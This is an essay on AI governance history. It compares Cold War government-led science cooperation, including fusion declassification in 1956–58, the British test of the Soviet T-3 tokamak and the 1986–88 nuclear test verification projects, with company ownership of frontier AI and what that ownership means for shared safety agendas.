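# Private companies at the frontier of AI and the state-run science cooperation of the Cold War

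## Who ran Cold War science and who runs frontier AI

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on science while each built weapons to destroy the other. The familiar examples are the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists from both blocs pooled observations of the Earth, and the Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Governments and national academies backed such projects. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now look to the Cold War for ways rivals might cooperate on safety.

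Companies run most of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them. Suppose Washington and Beijing drew up a shared safety agenda, a list of safety research problems that several companies or countries agree to work on, with some promise of staff, money, data or access. The researchers, the models and most of the computers would belong to firms that had not signed the agreement. Each government would have to bind its firms to do what it had promised, with a consequence if they did not. Whether governments can do this depends partly on how much the ownership of frontier AI differs from that of Cold War science.

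### Three powers of the state

In the 1950s and 1960s, a government that wanted to cooperate with a rival on science could declassify the research, fund it and assign people to do it.

Declassification is a government's decision to lift its own secrecy rules from information. This power was large because governments had claimed so much of the information. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and of related "processes and technical information of any kind", as Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The Act also barred exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy. These rules were severe, but because the government was the sole owner, it could change policy without the agreement of any private holder.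 By 1953 the United States was promoting Atoms for Peace, an initiative to spread nuclear materials and know-how for civilian purposes. Governments could even give safety technology to an enemy. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

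Governments also had influence over research because they funded it. In 1964 the federal government paid for about two-thirds of all research and development (R&D) in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research and Development Funding* (2021). Federal R&D spending that year was 1.86% of GDP, the highest share on record in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) brief *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). The federal share of basic research was even higher, averaging 70% between 1961 and 1970, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy. A laboratory that depended on public money had good reason to go along when its government decided to open a programme to foreigners.

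The power to commit people is harder to measure. A foreign ministry could promise a rival that a certain team would build an instrument or hand over its data, because the team worked for a ministry, a state academy or a laboratory under government contract. If the team refused, the government could replace its director or end the contract. The small number of governments helped too. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the Cold War made arms control easier because only two superpowers had to agree. Their point is about states, but it also applies to scientists, because each superpower could make commitments on behalf of most of those whose work was at stake.

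### Who owns frontier AI

Companies now build almost all leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, or 91.6%, and one to academia. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count is based on a hand-picked list, and "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Industry's share of frontier models is probably higher, since companies also build the models that take the most computing power to train.

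In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, by Epoch AI's count of leading AI chips sold in recent years.

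OpenAI and Anthropic, however, rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. A promise to give safety researchers time on a large cluster might therefore need consent from a cloud provider as well as the developer.

Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion in total on capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta at most $145 billion. SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, plans to spend no more than $88 billion. The total approaches the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. Much of the money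 buys data centres and chips that the companies rent to customers, so the total is not a research budget, but it does indicate who can afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion in the six years since its founding and spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

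Some of this change predates modern AI. The National Science Foundation's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise* notes that business funding of American R&D passed federal funding in the 1980s. NCSES estimates that in 2024 businesses funded R&D worth 2.54% of GDP, and the federal government funded 0.63%. A government trying to arrange joint research in semiconductors or pharmaceuticals would face many of the same owners' rights as in AI.

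China's leading AI developers are also companies, but the state has put more of its own money behind them. Quartz reported that private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Chinese government guidance funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in the country's AI firms since 2000. The private and state figures are not directly comparable, because the first cover one year and the second covers a quarter-century. Still, Beijing probably retains more influence as a funder over its developers than Washington does over its own.

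### How large is the break?

Henry Kissinger, a US secretary of state during the Cold War, and Graham Allison, a political scientist known for his work on the Cuban missile crisis, compared nuclear technology with AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Governments led the development of nuclear technology, they wrote, while entrepreneurs, technologists and companies are driving AI. Scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of any comparable government effort, and these firms were fighting one another for the lead. Kissinger and Allison therefore concluded that, as companies trade off risks against rewards, "national interests are certain to be underweighted".

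The ownership figures support Kissinger and Allison's account of who leads. Their prediction about national interests is weaker, because it rests only on the incentives of competition, and "certain" is a strong word for that. They also credit the major companies with recognising responsibilities to the country and to humanity as well as to shareholders, and they welcomed the joint pledge that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. But they did not think goodwill would be enough, and they wanted a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company releases a new model.

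A further problem with the argument is that the national interest, as a government sees it, may not coincide with safety. Vermeer's history of encryption describes such a case. For roughly two decades the US government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones, so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. In the dispute over these controls, companies and academics wanted the more secure product. The controls slowed the use of encryption at home and left behind standards with a deliberately weak "export-grade" option. As late as 2023, researchers found vulnerabilities of this kind in a radio standard that public safety organisations use.

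Klyman and Piliero focus more on what governments can do than on what companies want. Even under harsh restrictions, they argue, governments "lack a monopoly on the chips, talent, and scientific knowhow" that advanced AI requires. By their count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. This limits declassification, since a state cannot release information it does not hold. Klyman and Piliero still see some hope for agreements. Few countries make chips powerful enough to train advanced models, so governments can still control who gets them. They also point to the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and so gives governments a reason to compel good conduct.

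Vermeer offers the main reason to doubt that company leadership is new. He compares the governance of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that public-private interactions are "essential to most technology governance". The Internet is his most favourable case. The US Defense Department's research agency awarded the first contracts, the National Science Foundation ran the backbone network through the 1980s, and in 1995 the government handed that infrastructure to private operators. The government did lose control, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private standards body, later refused an American request to change its protocols to give the authorities lawful access to communications.

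In genetic engineering, scientists restricted their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, feared that they might create dangerous microbes, and halted certain experiments. Academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including five scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. No government had to commit anyone beforehand. But Vermeer attributes this success to a small community and a narrow technical question. When scientists called for a moratorium on heritable changes to human embryos four decades later, the commercial interests were larger, the ethical questions were harder, and no consensus emerged. Frontier AI looks much more like the embryo dispute than like Asilomar. Developers promptly ignored a 2023 call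 for a pause in AI research, including many who had signed it.

Vermeer's comparison thus narrows the claim that AI breaks with Cold War precedent, but does not refute it. The precedent Kissinger and Allison had in mind was nuclear technology, and Vermeer agrees that states kept control of decisions about nuclear governance and private parties had little opportunity to take part.

Even where governments led, people outside the civil service did much of the work. Contractors ran the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and universities and firms carried out a great deal of other federal research. Both arrangements continue today. Of the $142 billion that the federal government spent on R&D in 2023 (in 2017 dollars), $44 billion went to universities, $27 billion to businesses, and $61 billion to the government's own laboratories and to federally funded research centres, many of which are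 run by outside organisations, according to NCSES.

A Cold War weapons contractor therefore differed from a frontier AI company in who funded its work and who controlled the information, rather than in public or private ownership. The state paid for the contractor's work and controlled the information involved, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic work largely with investors' and customers' money on information of their own.

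### Secrets, shareholders and exports

Three bodies of law shape what such a company can promise. One is trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information from misappropriation as long as the company keeps it confidential. A company that publishes the information loses this protection, whereas a government that declassified a report had no such protection to lose. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models they released, by Stanford HAI's count.

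Company directors also owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, who may ask what they gain from research that helps a competitor. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more latitude, because they must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of others affected by the company. Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and intends to list its shares on Nasdaq.

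Export law restricts the transfer of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, in some cases even when the foreigner is in the United States. It has obstructed research meetings before. Vermeer relates that in the 1970s the National Security Agency warned the secretary of an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would violate the arms export rules. The state still has strong power to stop a company from sharing, but it cannot use an export licence to make a company share, because a licence only permits a release.

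### Five questions

Labeling a case "public" or "private" explains little, so it is more useful to ask the same five questions about every case, from a fusion exchange with Moscow to a testing agreement with an AI company.

1. Who held the knowledge? Documents may sit in a government archive while the skill to use them sits with a contractor's engineers.
2. Who could release it? The holder may lack the authority, as when a weapons laboratory needs a government's permission or an AI company needs an export licence.
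3. Who paid? A funder can attach conditions, and can withdraw.
4. Who could sign for those doing the work? A minister's signature is worth little to a rival if the researchers answer to a board of directors.
5. What followed a breach? The biologists who paused their experiments in the 1970s faced no set penalty. The Chinese scientist who announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018 had broken his government's regulations, and he went to prison for three years.

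## Fusion research, 1956 to 1969: governments open a secret programme

Controlled fusion is the attempt to draw usable power from the reaction that makes a hydrogen bomb explode, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The reaction needs temperatures of many millions of degrees, at which a gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of free electrons and bare nuclei. Researchers try to keep the plasma away from the walls of its container with magnetic fields. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each worked on the problem in secret. In September 1958 all three presented their results at a public conference in Geneva, and in 1969 British physicists went to Moscow to test a Soviet claim with their own instruments.

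### How fusion became secret

British fusion research began openly in universities. Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (1993) describes how it became secret in 1950. Early that year the authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who knew all about the fusion work, for spying. John Cockcroft, who directed the government's atomic laboratory at Harwell, argued that a fusion device might supply enough neutrons to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. In November a committee at Harwell agreed to hide both the prospect of a fusion reactor and the fact that Britain was trying to build one. Competition also played a part, as a paper for the meeting warned that others could take advantage of the fundamentals if they became widely known. Peter Thonemann, who had led the experiments at Oxford, opposed secrecy except on commercial grounds.

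George Thomson of Imperial College London withdrew a paper on thermonuclear reactions that he had submitted to a journal. He did not want classified work at his college, so in 1951 part of his group moved to a laboratory of Associated Electrical Industries, a private company. Two physicists who were unhappy about working in secret stayed behind, and their project ended. The company did its fusion research under a Harwell contract, and the state controlled the release of the secret results it held.

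The US Atomic Energy Commission funded fusion research under the name Project Sherwood. Much of the work took place at Princeton University and Los Alamos. A third group started in 1952 at Livermore, a new laboratory that combined nuclear weapons development with fusion, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*.

### Restricted Data

The Commission's power over this research came from a legal category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. This definition covered data on a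 fusion device that could breed plutonium.

The definition of Restricted Data listed subjects and did not mention who had produced the information. Military information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was "born classified", meaning it was secret from its creation until the Commission released it.

The same agency could lift the secrecy. Under section 142 of the Act, *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the Commission had to decide from time to time which data it could release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* shows that, until the Commission released data, section 141 barred any exchange of it with other nations beyond what the Act specifically authorised. Universities and companies that worked for the Commission accepted its secrecy rules in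 their contracts. The Commission could therefore release the results of every Sherwood laboratory by a single vote, whether or not the contractors agreed.

### From Harwell to Geneva

The Soviet Union was the first to open its programme. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, lectured at Harwell on his country's fusion experiments. He even disclosed that his colleagues had mistaken radioactivity from another process for a sure sign of fusion, as the New Zealand newspaper Press (1956) reported.

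According to *60 years ago*, an article by ITER, the international organisation building a large fusion reactor in France, this lecture began a "world fusion community". ITER finds no satisfactory explanation in archives or memoirs for why Kurchatov spoke so openly. He probably believed that no single country had the resources to solve the problem of fusion, and there is some sign that he enjoyed showing his hosts that Soviet science was at least as advanced as theirs.

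On 2 May a member of Parliament asked whether Britain could now release equivalent information about its own secret research, according to Hansard (1956), the official record of debates. Two weeks later the minister R. A. Butler replied that Kurchatov's lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification, Hansard shows. In Washington the Commission still kept the whole subject "rigidly secret", according to TIME's *Soviet-Controlled Fusion*.

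That September the Atomic Energy Commission voted three to one to seek common rules with Britain, according to the minutes of its *Meeting No. 1228* (1956). It proposed to release all basic technical information but keep secret any information or technology critical to developing a reactor. If Britain rejected these principles, the Commission would take no further steps. Commissioner Harold Vance explained that declassification would let more scientists contribute, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time to a working reactor.

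Lewis Strauss, the chairman, cast the vote against. After the war the United States had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and Strauss thought the Russians had probably used it to develop their own process. His colleague Willard Libby believed publication had improved the American process, and both men may have been right.

Britain and the United States jointly released a large amount of fusion research in January 1958. Physicists at Harwell had detected neutrons from their new machine, ZETA, and thought fusion had probably produced them. Butler agreed in the House of Commons that the achievement "ranks very high in the history of British science", according to Hansard's *Controlled Thermo-Nuclear Reactions*. Within months the physicists found that most of the neutrons came from another process. They had made much the same mistake Kurchatov had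 described at Harwell two years earlier.

On 30 August 1958 Strauss and the head of the British delegation to the Geneva conference announced that their countries had completely declassified their research on controlled fusion. Strauss had previously opposed a smaller release. The two governments expected the declassification to speed progress towards generating electricity, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies*, a newspaper report from the time.

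The UN-sponsored conference ran from 1 to 13 September and drew about 5,000 scientists, officials and observers, according to ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958*. Scientists from eleven countries submitted 109 papers on fusion, including 65 from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and nine from Britain. The Atomic Energy Commission also released a 216-page history of Project Sherwood, as TIME's *Monster Conference* reported.

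The Americans learned that the Soviet effort on the "pinch", a method of squeezing plasma with the magnetic field of its own current, was about as large as the American and British one. They also learned from Soviet theorists that fast electrons spiralling in a magnetic field might drain energy from very hot plasma, so that a power reactor might have to run hotter than expected. Prestige also mattered, and leading Sherwood scientists spent a major part of their time preparing and running the American exhibits.

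The governments kept the design of hydrogen bombs secret. In the United States it remained Restricted Data, and in 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the subject, although it did not claim that the author had seen classified documents.

### The test of the T-3 tokamak

Most Western machines of the following decade lost their heat too quickly to be promising. Physicists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow worked on the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel with a strong magnetic field around the ring and a large electric current through the plasma itself. At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, they reported electron temperatures of around 10 million degrees in a tokamak called T-3.

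Many Western physicists doubted the claim. The Soviet group relied heavily on magnetic measurements of the total energy in the plasma. A small number of very fast electrons could have inflated this figure while most of the plasma stayed much cooler. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet research, invited the British to check the temperature more directly.

ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* recounts that Britain's fusion laboratory at Culham, part of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), had a team ready by December. The team included the spectroscopist Nicol Peacock and Mike Forrest, a pioneer of laser scattering. They took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow and settled in at the institute in the spring of 1969. Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia less than a year earlier, and Forrest recalled, "We were a bit scared."

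The team used Thomson scattering, which meant firing a laser through the plasma and measuring the small amount of light that free electrons scattered out of the beam. Laser light has almost a single wavelength, but moving electrons shift it to longer or shorter wavelengths, depending on their direction and speed. The spread of wavelengths in the scattered light therefore shows the spread of electron speeds, which gives the temperature. The spread grows with the square root of the temperature. The brightness of the scattered light gives the density. A few very fast electrons add little to the light, so they could not make a cool plasma look hot.

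The team published the results in *Nature* in November, as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). They found electron temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or roughly 1 million to 10 million degrees, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. These figures agreed with those from other techniques where the team could compare them directly. Laser scattering on another Soviet tokamak, TM-3, gave a similar range of 150 to 1,200 electronvolts, according to *Measurement of the electron temperature and density distributions in the plasma*.

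This settled the dispute about electron temperature, but T-3 was not close to producing power. Fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei, which may be lower than that of the electrons, and on how long the plasma holds its heat. Even so, according to UKAEA's *Mission to Moscow*, the T-3 temperatures were far above those of any previous fusion machine. The results changed what other countries built. Princeton converted its largest machine, the Model C stellarator, into a tokamak in 1970. European countries later built the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak at Culham, and ITER's reactor is also a tokamak.

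### Which steps needed a government

Governments had to carry out the declassifications of 1956 to 1958 because they had imposed the secrecy. If no secrecy law applied, a company with the same results could have published them as soon as its directors were willing to give up a trade secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, an American company might have needed the Commission's permission to publish even work it had paid for itself.

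The Commission was never sure how far that power went. The historian Richard Hewlett traces the problem in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report. The Commission avoided the question in the 1950s because it kept nearly all relevant work under contracts or access agreements. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a cheaper way of enriching uranium. The staff first proposed letting companies see the Commission's data if they shared their own technical results and licensed their inventions to the government. The Commission then decided to apply its access rules to all centrifuge work, including work by companies that did not want its data.

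The staff drafted a broader rule for private research, but in 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had intended to give the Commission such sweeping authority. The New York City Bar Association called the draft unconstitutional. Companies worried about their proprietary information, which the Commission had not always kept from competitors. The Commission set the rule aside in 1969. That year KMS Industries, a Michigan firm, asked about its work on heating fusion fuel with lasers, which might also help weapon designers. The Commission went back to negotiating contracts that involved no payment but gave it a legal basis for control.

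Even in the nuclear field, the government had less control over an independent company than over a contractor. Declassification, like an export licence, permitted the release of results but did not require it. The Commission's laboratories depended on its money and presented their results at Geneva, but an independent company could have withheld its own.

The T-3 test is a better model for companies. It required a host willing to admit outsiders, visitors with an instrument the host did not control, and freedom to publish the result. A company could arrange all of this by contract, though a foreign visit might require visas and an export licence. It might even have the same motive as the Soviet physicists, who wanted to convince rivals who doubted their claim. In 1969, however, both laboratories belonged to states and had no shareholders who could object to helping a competitor. The British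 government paid for a test that mainly benefited a Soviet programme's reputation.

### Was fusion simply easy to open?

A sceptic could reply, with a good deal of truth, that governments opened fusion because it was not close to yielding a weapon or a product. The great powers already had hydrogen bombs, and in 1958 no country had a working fusion reactor to protect. Vance wanted more scientists involved because the problem was hard. But officials did not think the research was worthless. Cockcroft had feared a new source of plutonium, industrialists hoped for cheap power, and Strauss thought an earlier release had helped the Soviet bomb programme.

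The centrifuge is the sceptic's best evidence, because the same Commission handled it under the same law only a few years later. A country could easily have hidden a small centrifuge plant, and the market for nuclear technology was growing, so the Commission tightened its controls. By 1964, when the Commission's contractors were well ahead of private industry, its staff proposed cutting companies off from its centrifuge data altogether.

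Frontier AI companies already sell what they develop, so research that makes their models more capable is more like centrifuge research than the fusion research of 1958. Some safety research may be easier to share, especially methods for testing a claim about a model without revealing how its developer built it. Similarly, the British physicists could check the temperature of T-3 without learning how to build a bomb or a better tokamak.

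## The nuclear test measurements of 1986 to 1988

In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet nuclear test site. Like the British physicists who had measured the T-3 tokamak in 1969, they brought their own equipment to a place the Soviet Union could have kept closed. But while the British team had worked for a government laboratory, the Americans came from universities and worked under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Two years later the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

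A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but by 1985 neither had ratified the treaty. That August the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban.

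### A private agreement

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist, was a vice president of the Soviet Academy and an adviser to Gorbachev. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, he said that the Soviet Union would let foreigners place seismometers around its test site near Semipalatinsk. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC who was already working on a similar plan, describes the offer as an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy (Cochran, 2025). Velikhov hoped to pay for the work with private donations. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that he said, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed three stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement on 28 May.

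The American team needed Soviet permission to work near the test site. In a CNDSI Oral History Project *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran recalls that the team reached Moscow in early July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment and learned that it could not travel to the test area. He and Velikhov then signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success" of the research, and the authorities let the team travel there. On 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station, the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to support the agreement. In its resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to promote the project.

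Velikhov said in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1997) that he had spoken to Gorbachev and had permission beforehand. Cochran remembers that Velikhov never obtained all the permissions he needed. Gorbachev may have approved the idea before other officials agreed to the details. Either way, only the American side of the agreement was private.

Foundations paid for most of the American work. They included the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, 1987). The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks (Cochran, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, 1987). It expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year (NRDC, *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). The Scripps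 Institution of Oceanography, part of the University of California, San Diego, lent much of the initial equipment. The Soviet side built the permanent stations, with power lines, staff trailers, and boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep.

The seismologists measured background noise, earthquakes and industrial explosions to find out how small a nuclear test such stations could detect. One worry was that a country might muffle a test by setting off the device in a large cavern. Explosions produce more high-frequency vibration than earthquakes, so the team used instruments that could record it and put some of them in boreholes, away from surface noise.

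In September 1987 the Soviet side detonated three chemical charges near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. The scientists had designed them to resemble a muffled 1-kiloton nuclear test. All three stations recorded strong signals. By chance, waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand arrived just before those from one of the explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two signals apart. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that Charles Archambeau, who directed the American research, concluded that stations could detect such explosions from well beyond 1,000 kilometres. He was extrapolating, since the three stations were within about 200 kilometres of the test site.

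The stations could not record Soviet nuclear tests because the Soviet government, which resumed testing in February 1987, made the team switch off the instruments each time. A military officer flew to each station a few days before a test to seal the equipment, and an official returned the day after. Getting the team back took so long that the stations were out of operation about half the time in the first weeks. Through this arrangement, the NRDC did learn in advance when tests would happen, which the government had previously kept to itself.

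### Help and obstruction from Washington

Before the first trip to Moscow, DeWind and Cochran briefed the State Department. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, wrote back reminding them of government policy but neither endorsed nor opposed their plan, and they took this as consent. The Commerce Department then granted an export licence for the seismic equipment in just over a week.

An earlier plan had failed at this step. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then withheld the equipment because of technology export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993). By October 1988 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy had a station at Obninsk, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a paper given at an American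 Association for the Advancement of Science colloquium.

The US government was less helpful when Soviet seismologists wanted to visit. It refused to let them see the proposed station sites around the Nevada Test Site unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yields. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that officials would not admit the seismologists to the sites because they did not represent the Soviet government. Moscow refused to let them attend the demonstration, so they received permission to stay for only seven days. They went to La Jolla, California, and helped choose the Nevada stations from slides, rock samples and geological maps.

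American seismologists put temporary instruments at those stations in February 1987 without their Soviet partners. Soviet scientists finally reached Nevada in 1988. On 29 April that year, the project calibrated the instruments by detonating 10 tons of TNT under the Black Rock Desert. The Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* also records this test.

### The dispute over yields

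The Reagan administration argued that seismology could not show whether Soviet tests stayed below 150 kilotons, so it wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX. For most of the 1980s, the administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Seismologists first measure the magnitude of an explosion from its P waves, the compression waves that usually arrive first. They then convert magnitude into yield using past explosions of known size. Van der Vink and Paine give the general relationship as:

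M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that seismologists derive from earlier tests. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock below each test site. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens P waves more than the cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. LONGSHOT, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, showed the size of this effect, since the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted the need for a correction but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Soviet tests near the limit could therefore look like violations.

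The seismic estimates also had random error. American officials described them as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing that small. It was equally likely to appear larger than 600 kilotons, and a government planning to cheat could not control whether the error made a test look smaller or larger.

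Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining estimates from several kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, their combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Combining methods did not reduce the bias. Correcting that required explosions of known yield or better information about the rock. The NRDC stations in Kazakhstan helped by recording American tests, which provided the first unclassified data on how much P waves weakened between the two test areas. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

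CORRTEX is a hydrodynamic method, meaning it measures the shock wave close to the explosion. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a recorder tracks how quickly it shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the surrounding rock.

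The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock American testers knew. The method avoided the problem of deep rock between the test site and distant stations, but it depended heavily on local conditions. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between cable and explosion would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Estimates also varied with the data used. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, they averaged 110 kilotons with roughly the first 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 with a narrower selection. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that hydrodynamic measurement would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

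*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that the remote seismic methods then in use were not accurate enough to verify the treaty. This is compatible with the judgement of the Office of Technology Assessment, which was describing what seismologists could achieve after calibration, and calibration required Soviet cooperation.

A larger disagreement concerned the purpose of measurement. CORRTEX requires a hole beside the device before the explosion, so it can verify a limit on declared tests but cannot detect secret ones. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted it to delay a complete ban. Christopher Paine worked for the NRDC and was not neutral, but they also quote Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban. Gaffney wrote in 1988, soon after leaving the Pentagon, that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues" because they would help delay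 a ban.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to resume negotiations on nuclear testing, beginning with better verification of the 1974 treaty. Specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to compare their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister signed the agreement for the experiment in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons, and both would measure each yield on site.

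The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to newspaper reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured its yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The American negotiator insisted that the test was clearly below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. An error of 30% could easily make a legal test look slightly too large, so the CORRTEX readings did not mean the method had failed. But American officials had been much less forgiving of uncertainty in the measurements of Soviet tests.

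The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site hydrodynamic results. Sykes sat on the committee that directed the NRDC project's American research, and a single explosion cannot establish a method's usual accuracy. Even so, the calibration curves they used had been derived before the test, so the agreement supported their view that past Soviet tests had complied with the treaty.

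In June 1990 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed a new protocol that allowed each country to take hydrodynamic and seismic measurements inside the other. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force that December. By then the limit mattered less militarily, because more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads and designers could learn more from smaller explosions. Since 1976 the United States had conducted about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

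### Laboratories that the state owned

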